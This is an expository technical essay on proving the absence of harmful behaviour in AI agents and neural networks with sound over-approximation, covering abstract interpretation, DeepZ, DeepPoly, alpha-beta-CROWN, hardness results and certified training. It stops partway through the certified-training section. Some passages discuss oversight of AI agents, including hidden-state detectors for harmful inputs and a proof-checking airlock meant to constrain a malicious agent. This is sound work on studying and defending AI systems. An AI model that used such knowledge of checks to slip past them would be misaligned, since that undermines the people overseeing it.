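# Proving the absence of harmful agent behavior with sound over-approximation

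## What a certificate of safe behavior claims

Formal verification proves facts about everything a system can do, whereas testing observes what it did on some occasions. Successfully verifying an AI agent produces a certificate, which is a machine-computed proof that every behavior covered by a stated model satisfies a stated property, such as a vehicle never touching a wall. An interesting agent has too many possible behaviors to list, so a verifier usually computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behavior and perhaps some impossible ones. Showing that this set contains no harmful behavior proves that the agent does nothing harmful.

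Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in *Abstract interpretation* (1977) as a way to analyze ordinary computer programs. Its best-known industrial success is a program called Astrée. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. The software had 132,000 lines of C, and the proof took an hour and twenty minutes on a desktop PC. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380's flight control code before that aircraft's first flight in April 2005. These proofs covered only run-time errors, and software without such errors can still control the plane badly. They also applied only to a restricted kind of program, with no recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

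Since 2018, researchers have applied the same theory to neural networks. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) surveys verifiers that handle networks of up to a million neurons. Much of that work concerns a single decision, such as whether a classifier gives a picture the same label after a rotation of a few degrees. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes what it sees next.

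### One cart, three verdicts

As an example, a warehouse cart runs on a straight track that ends at a wall. An agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does next. The cart's policy takes the distance to the wall as input and commands a move of half that distance. The wheels slip, so the cart may travel up to 10 cm more or less than commanded. It starts between 4 and 6 m from the wall.

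A trace is the record of one run, here a list of distances such as 4, 1.9, 0.85. A safety property requires that no trace ever enters an unsafe set, here any distance of zero or less. Eventual arrival is a different kind of property, and a safety certificate gives no information about it, since a cart that never moves is also safe. Similarly, Singh and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label is fully robust but useless.

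To verify the cart, the verifier halves both ends of the range of possible distances at each step, then widens the range by 10 cm at each end. After one step the cart is between 1.9 and 3.1 m from the wall, after two between 0.85 and 1.65 m, and after four between 0.0625 and 0.5625 m. None of the ranges reaches zero, so the verdict is *proved* for a horizon of four steps.

On the fifth step the range is about −0.07 to 0.38 m. This time the overlap corresponds to a real collision, because a cart that starts at 4 m and slips 10 cm forward every time hits the wall. The verdict is *violated*, with that trace as the counterexample.

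A cruder verifier might keep one range for the distance and another for the ordered move, and subtract the second from the first. At the start the distance is 4 to 6 m and the move is 2 to 3 m, which leaves 1 to 4 m, or 0.9 to 4.1 m with slip. Another step of the same arithmetic gives −1.25 to 3.75 m. This range includes collisions, but no cart can produce them, because it would have to order a move of 2.05 m while 0.9 m from the wall, and the policy orders that move only from 4.1 m away. The crude verifier finds no real trace that hits the wall but cannot rule one out, so its verdict is *unknown*. The finer calculation proved the same cart and policy safe over the same two steps. The results differ only because of precision, which is how closely the computed set fits the true one.

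Both calculations are sound, meaning neither returns "proved" when the model violates the property. A complete verifier would also, given enough time, prove every property that holds. Completeness is hard to achieve. Verification of arbitrary programs is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. For standard feedforward networks built from ReLU units (each outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger), robustness is decidable but NP-complete, so the worst cases may take impractically long. As Singh and colleagues explain, state-of-the-art verifiers therefore give up completeness and keep soundness.

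*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) extends the point to AI safety rules. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The paper proves that no fixed formal system can certify all rule-abiding behaviors once their complexity passes some threshold. The theorem guarantees that such uncertifiable behaviors exist, but it doesn't show that any particular agent's behavior is one of them. When an engineer gets an unknown verdict, the cause is usually a loose bound.

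Unknown verdicts are still a serious problem because, although they are not evidence of danger, they do not clear software to fly. The Astrée team estimates that general-purpose analyzers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20 percent of a C program's basic operations, and even a 1 percent rate leaves a thousand doubtful cases in a program with 100,000 operations. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write that even the small number of false alarms Astrée first produced had to be reduced to zero.

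### Why testing cannot replace the proof

Testing the five-step cart from a start of 5 m, with each slip drawn evenly from its range, will produce a collision in roughly one run in 600. A hundred runs will therefore include no collision about 84 percent of the time. More runs would help with a cart this simple, but they help much less when the failure needs an input that nobody thought of drawing.

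In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Patrick Cousot explains the difference in terms of sets. Testing examines a subset of the possible traces and can miss a bad one, whereas an over-approximation is a superset that includes every possible trace, good or bad. He makes the same objection to methods that explore only the beginning of every trace, because they miss later errors. For example, the cart's four-step certificate is correct, but the cart collides on the fifth step.

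Testing every input can be impractical even when the number of inputs is finite. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the structure of the mechanism. The verifiers that Singh and colleagues cover use the network's weights, so an outsider who can only send queries to a closed model can't run them.

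### The five premises

"The verifier returned *proved*" and "the agent will do no harm" are different statements. Five premises connect them:

1. The computed set contains every behavior of the modeled system, that is, of the verified policy together with the environment model.
2. The computed set does not meet the unsafe set.
3. Everything harmful lies in the unsafe set.
4. The environment model includes everything the real environment can do.
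5. The deployed program computes what the verified model computes.

Write R for the behaviors of the real system, M for those of the modeled system, A for the computed set, U for the unsafe set and H for the harmful behaviors. Premises 4 and 5 together give R ⊆ M, since the real agent is then the modeled agent and meets only situations that the model allows. Premise 1 is M ⊆ A, so R ⊆ A. By premise 2, A and U have nothing in common, and by premise 3, H ⊆ U. So R and H have nothing in common, and the real system does no harm over the horizon that the certificate covers. (Premise 5 asks for slightly more than the argument needs. It would be enough for the deployed program's actions to stay among those that the model permits.)

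The cart shows that the argument needs all five premises. If a programmer forgets the slip when writing the verifier, the computed range after five steps is 0.125 to 0.1875 m, which is clear of the wall, and the verifier returns "proved" for a cart that can hit it. This failure of premise 1 is why verifiers need their own soundness proofs. Premise 2 fails in the correct five-step calculation, where the collision is real, and also in the crude two-step one, where it is not. When premise 2 fails, the calculation therefore leaves open whether the cart can hit the wall.

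Premise 3 fails if somebody is standing against the wall. The cart can end its fourth step 6 cm from the wall, which satisfies the specification but injures the person. Premise 4 fails if oil on the floor doubles the slip to 20 cm, because a cart starting at 4 m can then reach the wall on the fourth step, inside the certified horizon.

For premise 5, suppose the motor controller rounds each ordered move up to the next 10 cm. The cart can then touch the wall on the fourth step. Rounding errors in actual programs can be much larger. The Astrée team gives a short C program that adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number, and takes the difference of the results. The exact answer is 2, but the program prints 134217728 because its number format cannot hold enough digits to represent both results exactly.

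A certificate establishes only premises 1 and 2. These are mathematical statements about a model, and a verifier can write out its proof of them for a separate program to check. Premises 3, 4 and 5 relate the mathematics to people, surroundings and machines, so they need other kinds of evidence.

The same division appears in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which takes a quite different approach and never analyzes the agent. For each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call complies with an agreed contract, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before the call runs. The paper's example is a travel booking with a budget of 2,000 euros, a passport that may go only to the consulate, and hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The contract holds even against a malicious agent. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software,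 the descriptions of what each tool does in the world, and their own wording of the contract. The hotel ratings, for example, come from an AI model that both parties choose at signing, and the contract treats its ratings as true. The guarantee therefore depends on premise 3 here too, because if the model gives a terrible hotel an 8, the booking still satisfies the contract.

### Abstractions that do not enclose

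Several lines of work on AI use the vocabulary of abstraction without providing premise 1.

In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) record a language model's hidden states (its internal activations) while it processes sample data. They group these into abstract states and estimate how often the model passes from one to another. They use the resulting Markov chain, a table of states and transition probabilities, as a stand-in for the model to look for abnormal behavior. The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal input, reaches 0.83 for adversarial attacks.

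*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2026) improves on this by keeping only the directions in the hidden states that track safety. Its default version takes 640 example texts, reduces the activations to eight numbers and sorts them into 32 clusters. Its average AUC is 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations on test data from the same sources as the examples. At the threshold tuned for accuracy, it detects an average of 87 percent of harmful inputs from other datasets, but only 53 percent when the underlying model is Koala.

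Those numbers are respectable for a detector, but the way ReGA builds its abstraction rules out a proof. A sound abstraction must include a transition from cluster P to cluster Q whenever any hidden state in P can lead to any hidden state in Q. ReGA counts transitions in the safe examples, so a step that appears in none of them gets probability zero even if the model can take it. In Cousot's terms, the abstraction covers only a subset of the behaviors, which makes it a form of testing.

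*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) borrows a different part of the theory, the lattice, which is an ordered structure in which any two elements have a least upper bound. The lattice holds evidence instead of the abstract sets that classical analyzers put in it. A language model investigates claims about a program, for example that a third-party parser is safe, and grades the evidence for and against each claim as absent, weak or strong. Grades can only rise, so the process must stop if the number of claims is bounded. The result is a stable record of the model's judgments, which Mitchell and Wang say is not a sound over-approximation of what the program does. If the model consistently misreads evidence, the framework makes the errors visible but does not correct them. Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the framework.

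Causal abstraction, a method from interpretability research, pairs parts of a neural network with the variables of a small, human-readable causal model. Researchers check the pairing by overwriting an activation with the value it takes on another input, then seeing whether the output changes as the small model predicts. Good agreement is evidence about how the network works on the inputs they tried, but it doesn't bound what the network does on other inputs.

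## How an abstraction encloses everything a network can compute

For the cart, one line of arithmetic per step established the first premise, enclosure. A neural network applies thousands of operations between its input and its output, too many to check at once, so verifiers prove enclosure separately for each kind of operation and then chain the operations together.

### Soundness, one operation at a time

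A computer can't store an infinite set point by point, so a verifier stores a short description of it. An abstract domain is the family of shapes the verifier can describe. The concretization function γ maps a description D to the set of points it represents. In the box domain, D lists a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and γ(D) is the set of all points within those bounds.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares three domains by enclosing the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) in a shape from each. The box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. The zonotope, a convex shape with flat sides that is unchanged by a half turn about its center, contains seven. The convex polyhedron, which needs no such symmetry, contains five. The tighter shapes require more computation.

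An abstract transformer T_f carries a description through an operation f. Write f(S) for the set of results that f gives on the points of S. The transformer is sound if, for every description D,

f(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T_f(D)).

In other words, whatever f can produce from a point in the old shape lies in the new shape. Now suppose that a second operation g follows f and has a sound transformer T_g of its own. Two lines prove that the pair is sound:

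1. g(f(γ(D))) ⊆ g(γ(T_f(D))), because T_f is sound and adding points to a set can only add results.
2. g(γ(T_f(D))) ⊆ γ(T_g(T_f(D))), because T_g is sound for every description, including T_f(D).

Repeating the argument for each layer covers a network of any depth. If the first shape encloses every allowed input, the last one encloses every possible output, and the verifier only has to check whether the last shape touches the unsafe set. To add a new type of layer, an engineer has to prove one new transformer sound but doesn't have to change the rest of the verifier.

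Precision doesn't carry over in the same way. Singh and colleagues point out in their survey that chaining the best possible transformers for two operations may not give the best transformer for their composition. A network with two inputs is enough to show this.

### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

The network takes inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and outputs

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

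The network first uses affine operations (weighted sums, possibly with a constant added) to compute s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. It then applies ReLU to each and adds the results with another affine operation.

How hard a ReLU is to enclose depends on the range [l, u] of its input. The ReLU passes its input through unchanged if l is at least zero, and always outputs zero if u is at most zero. Zonotopes and linear bounds describe both cases exactly. Unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive, are harder to enclose. Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, since s and d each range from −2 to 2.

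The interval domain represents each variable xᵢ by one range [lᵢ, uᵢ]. For a weighted sum b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the upper bound is b plus wᵢuᵢ for every positive weight and wᵢlᵢ for every negative one. The lower bound is the same sum with lᵢ and uᵢ swapped. A ReLU maps the range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the example, each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4.

The network can't output 4, because s equals 2 only when x₂ is 1, and d equals 2 only when x₂ is −1. Each transformer produced the tightest possible box, but a box can't record that s and d depend on the same x₂.

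Zonotopes record how variables depend on one another. The verifier writes each variable as a center plus multiples of shared noise symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, if x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, then s = x₁ + x₂ = e₁ + e₂ and d = x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂. Affine operations are exact because the verifier adds up the coefficients. A variable's range is its center plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

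DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) present in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. With input x in [l, u], it sets

ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The new symbol e stands for the position between the lines. The lower line is λx, which never exceeds ReLU(x) because λ is between 0 and 1. The upper line is λx + 2μ, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upward, so it never rises above this line between them. Other slopes would also be sound, but DeepZ uses this one because it gives the strip with the smallest area.

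In the example, λ and μ are both ½. The first ReLU becomes ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₃ and the second becomes ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₄. Adding them cancels e₂ and leaves

y = 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower bound has slipped from 0 to −1, even though a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative. The strip around each ReLU dips below zero, which the box never did. A verifier can run both analyses and intersect the results, since a true output has to lie in both ranges, and that gives 0 to 3.

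The third domain gives each variable a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier variables. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) developed it for the verifier DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) describe essentially the same method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable ReLU the bounds are

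αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λx − λl, where λ = u/(u − l) and α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line has slope u/(u − l) and offset −ul/(u − l), the same as in DeepZ. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α no longer has to match the upper line's. DeepPoly sets α to 0 when u is at most −l and to 1 otherwise, which makes the enclosed triangle as small as possible. Choosing the two slopes separately let CROWN certify perturbations up to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin could, an earlier method that kept the slopes equal.

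The precision comes from substituting these bounds backward. To bound y from above, the verifier replaces every variable that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and every variable that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the example, the ReLUs are at most s/2 + 1 and d/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (s + d)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

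If the verifier had stopped one step earlier and substituted the ranges of s and d, it would have got 4 again. The backward pass takes little compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation. In a deeper network, the verifier also needs l and u for each ReLU in later layers, which it can get by starting the same procedure from that unit.

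DeepPoly keeps only one lower line and one upper line for each ReLU to limit the number of bounds. Both 0 and x are valid lower lines, since ReLU(x) is at least as large as each, and keeping both would make the approximation tighter. But a variable that adds two unstable ReLUs would then have four lower bounds after substitution, and one that adds thirty would have about a billion.

The true maximum of y comes from considering what the ReLUs do in each case:

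- If s and d are both at least zero, y = s + d = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only s is, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only d is, y = x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2.
- If both are negative, y = 0.

The input (1, 0) reaches 2, so no smaller bound is possible. Whether the bounds of 4 and 3 are good enough depends on the claim that someone wants to prove:

| Method | Upper bound on y | "y is at most 3.5" | "y is at most 2.5" |
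|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | unknown | unknown |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3 | proved | unknown |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | 3 | proved | unknown |
| Both ReLUs split into cases | 2 | proved | proved |

Both claims are true, so every "unknown" in the table is due to the method.

### From AI2 to DeepPoly

Before 2018, the main way to prove facts about a ReLU network was to give a constraint solver an exact description of it. Zhang and colleagues report that one such solver, Reluplex, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and five inputs.

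AI2 was the first verifier to apply abstract interpretation to networks of realistic size. It handled convolutional image classifiers with 53,000 neurons and fully connected ones with 1,800. It checked whether a classifier's label stayed the same when any pixels above a brightness threshold became brighter, each independently and by any amount up to full white. One image of a handwritten 8 had 84 such pixels, which allowed more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ brightened images in 64-bit arithmetic. AI2 proved in a single run that a convolutional network labeled all of them 8. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes to prove properties that took Reluplex hours.

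The evaluation used only ten images from each of two datasets and six brightness thresholds, but AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes, which showed that the choice of domain matters in practice. AI2's weak point was its treatment of ReLU. It cut the zonotope at zero, processed the two parts separately and then enclosed both results in a new zonotope, which was slow and added many impossible points.

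DeepZ replaced that procedure with a formula, based on two parallel lines, that the verifier can apply to every unit in a layer at once. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, it reached a verified accuracy of 97 percent when every pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. DeepPoly handled networks of the same size and proved more properties than DeepZ and AI2 in the DeepPoly paper's tests.

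DeepPoly also produced the first proofs that a classifier withstands rotation when the rotated image is computed by blending neighboring pixels. One box containing all rotated versions of an image is too loose to prove anything useful over a wide range of angles, so Singh and colleagues divided the range into small intervals, then computed and verified a box of pixel values for each. Together, these checks covered every rotation in the range, applied to every image within a small pixel change of the original.

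DeepZ and DeepPoly also account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. They round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which keeps every value the network can compute inside the bounds. Reluplex and Fast-Lin didn't do this, so their "proved" verdicts could in principle be wrong.

### Branch and bound in alpha-beta-CROWN

Dividing the angles and splitting the ReLUs into cases are both forms of branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem. If that doesn't settle the claim, it divides the problem in two, bounds each part, and keeps dividing the parts that remain unsettled.

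To prove that y is at most 2.5, suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of s. When s is negative, y equals ReLU(d), which the linear bound caps at 2, so the claim holds in this case. When s is at least zero, the bound is s + d/2 + 1, which can reach 3. The verifier therefore splits this case on the sign of d, and the bound is at most 2 in both halves. The proof needs three final cases instead of four because the case where s is negative didn't need a second split.

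Alpha-beta-CROWN, a widely used verifier built on CROWN, combines this search with better bounds. In the workflow that Li and colleagues describe, it first uses gradient descent to look for a counterexample, which would rule out a proof. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds. If that is inconclusive, it starts branching, usually under a time limit, and returns "unknown" if time runs out.

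The "alpha" refers to the free slope α in the lower line. DeepPoly fixes it at 0 or 1, but neither choice may be the right one for the claim at hand. Take the claim that y is never less than x₁. With the same slope for both ReLUs, the lower bound is

y − x₁ ≥ α(s + d) − x₁ = (2α − 1)x₁.

With α = 0 or α = 1, this bound can be as low as −1, so the claim stays unproved. The bound is zero for every input when α = ½, which proves the claim without branching. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for slopes that raise the lower bound.

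Optimizing α does not tighten the upper bound of 2.5 on y, because that bound depends only on the upper lines. In deeper networks it can help indirectly, because better slopes in early layers narrow the ranges of later ReLUs, and a narrower range moves the upper line closer to the ReLU.

The "beta" refers to a way of using the information each split creates. Suppose a verifier fixes α at zero and tries to prove that y is at least x₁ by splitting both ReLUs. When both are off, y is zero, and the claim becomes x₁ ≤ 0. The input box allows x₁ = 1, so the lower bound on y − x₁ is −1. The other three cases also give −1 over the full box. The verifier then has no ReLU left to split and still can't prove the claim, even though it is true.

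What it left out is the definition of each case. When both ReLUs are off, s and d are both negative, and x₁ is half their sum, so x₁ is negative too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring in this information with Lagrange multipliers. For each ReLU that a split has turned off, the verifier adds β times the ReLU's input to the expression it wants to bound from below, where β is at least zero. The input is negative in that case, so the addition can only lower the expression, and a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one. With β = ½ for both ReLUs,

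−x₁ + ½s + ½d = 0,

and the case is proved. For a ReLU that a split has turned on, the verifier subtracts β times its input instead. Multipliers of ½ settle the other three cases too.

Every α from 0 to 1 and every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the result stays sound even if the search for good values stops early or finds poor ones. Earlier verifiers passed each case to a linear programming solver, which can use the split constraints but runs poorly on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster than these verifiers on a common image benchmark.

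The choice of which ReLU to split also affects the running time. In one strategy that Wang and colleagues test, the verifier quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound, then computes actual bounds for the few most promising candidates and chooses the split with the best bound.

When a system has few inputs, as many control problems do, the verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Splitting the example's square of inputs into quarters lowers the linear upper bound from 3 to 2.5, which is just enough to prove the second claim. Halving the sides again gives 2.25. The bound stays slightly above 2 however many times the verifier repeats this, because some small square at a corner always contains an unstable ReLU. Splitting the two ReLUs gives exactly 2. Input splitting also becomes impractical with many inputs, since halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel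 image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Alpha-beta-CROWN can also tighten bounds with cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every real behavior satisfies but some points in the over-approximation violate. The bounds so far treat each ReLU separately, and for the example they give y ≤ x₁ + 2. The tighter inequality y ≤ x₁ + 1 also holds, because y − x₁ − 1 is a convex function of the inputs, so it is largest at a corner of the square, and it is zero at all four corners. Adding this inequality lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without any splitting. Checking the corners is easy with two inputs, but useful inequalities are much harder to find in a large network.

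### Why the search can finish, and why it may take too long

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once the verifier has split every unstable one, the network computes a single affine function in each case, on inputs defined by linear inequalities. Finding the function's lowest value on those inputs is a linear program, and with the best multipliers, the bound of Wang and colleagues equals that lowest value. Each case then yields either a proof or an input that violates the claim.

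The argument depends on the split constraints and on ReLU being piecewise linear. Without the constraints, the verifier can run out of ReLUs to split without reaching an answer, as in the example. A network with smooth units such as tanh doesn't consist of finitely many affine pieces, so splitting its units by sign never makes it exactly linear.

However, finishing can take a very long time, because a network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ cases. With 50 unstable ReLUs, there can be about 10¹⁵ cases. Image classifiers have tens of thousands of ReLUs, though many are stable when the input region is small.

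A cleverer way of splitting is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. The obstacle is the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier, which Singh and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues' 2017 work on Reluplex. A short construction shows where the hardness comes from. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, where each clause requires at least one of three literals to be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. The corresponding network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 − x standing for the negation, and its output is the sum of these terms:

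- for each variable, ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)
- for each clause with literals a, b and c, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

No term can exceed 1. A variable's term equals 1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, a clause's term equals 1 only if at least one of its literals does. The output can therefore reach n + m if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

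A verifier that could quickly settle every claim of the form "the output stays below n + m" could also quickly solve every such formula. Every known algorithm for solving these formulas takes exponential time in the worst case, though a particular network may need only a few splits.

In practice, a verifier may reach its time limit before it finishes. It can still report the lowest bound among all the parts it has examined, because together they cover the whole input region. Wang and colleagues used their complete verifier this way on networks too large for it to finish verifying, and it certified more images than several methods designed to be incomplete.

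## How much precision is lost, and what recovers it

The gap is the distance between the bound a verifier computes and the true extreme value. For the two-input network of the last section, the interval bound has a gap of 2 and the linear bound has a gap of 1. A gap is harmless as long as the bound excludes the unsafe set, but in larger networks it can grow until the bound is useless.

Depth and width are enough to make interval arithmetic lose precision. For example, a layer can turn (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2), with added constants that keep every ReLU on. Apart from the constants, applying this layer twice gives back x₁ and x₂, so the true range is no wider after 20 layers than at the start. Interval arithmetic doesn't track the cancellation, so each layer multiplies the width of the computed range by √2. After 20 layers, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide. A larger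 layer of the same kind mixes n variables with weights of ±1/√n and multiplies the width of the computed range by √n. With 1,024 variables, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide after only two layers.

Zonotopes and linear bounds lose no precision on these networks, which have no unstable ReLUs. In networks that do have some, the loss depends on the size of the input region. Suppose a ReLU's input is 1 at the center of the region and can move by r in either direction. Up to r = 1, the unit is stable and the enclosure is exact. Beyond that, the upper line rises above the true graph by as much as (r² − 1)/(2r), which is 0.75 for r = 2 and 1.875 for r = 4. A larger region therefore makes more units unstable and loosens the bound on each of them. Later layers receive ranges that are too wide, which makes still more of their units unstable.

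### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

How much precision interval arithmetic loses depends on the network, not only on the function it computes. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals x, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2. For a network that outputs x directly, it gives the exact range, 0 to 1. Perhaps choosing a good network could always make the intervals tight enough.

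Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to almost every activation function used in practice. It also proves that no efficient method can construct such networks in general.

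Two later theorems seem to suggest the opposite. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels, and ask for a classifier that keeps each label within a radius α of its point. If the network has one hidden layer, interval analysis can't prove this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = ½, it fails for 9 or more. A one-hidden-layer network that classifies the points robustly always exists, so the failure comes from the analysis. The second theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth or shape. For a certain set of three points, interval analysis can't prove any single network robust at every radius below the one where the neighborhoods touch.

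These results are compatible with the existence theorem because that theorem fixes δ first, and the network depends on it. Suppose the output has to be positive between −3 and −1 and negative between −1 and 1. Since the output is continuous, it is zero at −1 and within δ of zero close to that point, where bounds that are only correct to within δ can't determine its sign. A network with a smaller δ shrinks this region but never removes it. So for each radius below the limit some network has a proof, but no single network has a proof for all of them. The one-hidden-layer theorem doesn't conflict either, because the existence theorem may use more layers. Two hidden layers are enough, as Mirman and colleagues note.

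They also present their theorems as an explanation for the poor accuracy of provably robust image classifiers. In the three-point case this explanation is unconvincing, because the neighborhoods in the usual image tests are small and far apart.

### The convex barrier

Linear bounds can lose precision even when they are as tight as possible for each ReLU. The tightest convex shape around one ReLU's graph is a triangle, formed by the lower lines 0 and x and the upper line. A verifier could keep all three lines for every unit and pass the whole system to a linear programming solver. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input, can give a tighter bound. In the two-input example, the bound is still 3, because at the input (1, 0) both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, but the triangles allow each of them to output 1.5.

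In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much the best possible relaxation of this kind would help. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve it exactly for networks trained on handwritten digits and on small color photographs. They compared the results with a gradient-based attack, because no sound verifier can certify an image that the attack breaks. Existing fast verifiers failed to certify many of the images that survived the attack, and the exact solution did not significantly reduce that number, which showed that the fast verifiers were already close to the limit of their approach.

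One way past the barrier is to relate a ReLU's output to each variable in its input sum, not just to the sum. For example, the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the bound on the result is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5. The inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ also holds and gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle can't express it because the triangle's inequalities use only the difference x₁ − x₂, not x₂ itself. In the experiments of *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), a fast algorithm that used tighter inequalities for single neurons outperformed the strongest possible algorithm based on triangles.

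Rewriting the network would not have made the triangle bounds exact here. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions each relaxation can bound exactly, given a suitable network. With one input, triangles and DeepPoly can exactly bound every convex function made of finitely many straight pieces, but intervals cannot. With two inputs, no ReLU network that computes their maximum has exact triangle bounds.

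Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs jointly. The cutting plane y ≤ x₁ + 1 from the last section is an example, and it closed the gap completely. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that such relaxations cannot close every gap, however much computing power is available. This holds even for an idealized verifier that finds the tightest convex shape around each entire layer.

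Their counterexample is a small network whose first layer maps a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂). These pairs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on that whole set. But a convex shape that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0, so the verifier can't even prove that the output is at least 0.5. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

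Relaxing several layers together can still produce an arbitrarily large error. If each group contains a fixed fraction of the layers smaller than the whole, inserting layers that merely copy their input can ensure that no group spans both the spikes and the final computation. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and finding it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues extended the result to sigmoid and tanh networks and checked their proofs in Lean.

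They also found that every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, has some network that the layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range in advance and isn't useful as a verification method. Splitting the problem into subproblems is more practical. In the worst case, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with the idealized multi-neuron relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Each subproblem takes longer to bound, so the total time saved depends on how quickly a verifier can approximate the idealized relaxation.

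### Training a network to be verifiable

The gap depends on the network, so developers can also train networks to have a small gap. Certified training does this by including the verifier's bounds in the loss function.

Let zⱼ be a classifier's score for class j, and let t be the correct class. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−(zₜ − zⱼ))),

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes. Now let mⱼ be a verified lower bound on zₜ − zⱼ over every allowed perturbation of the image. The certified loss is

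log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

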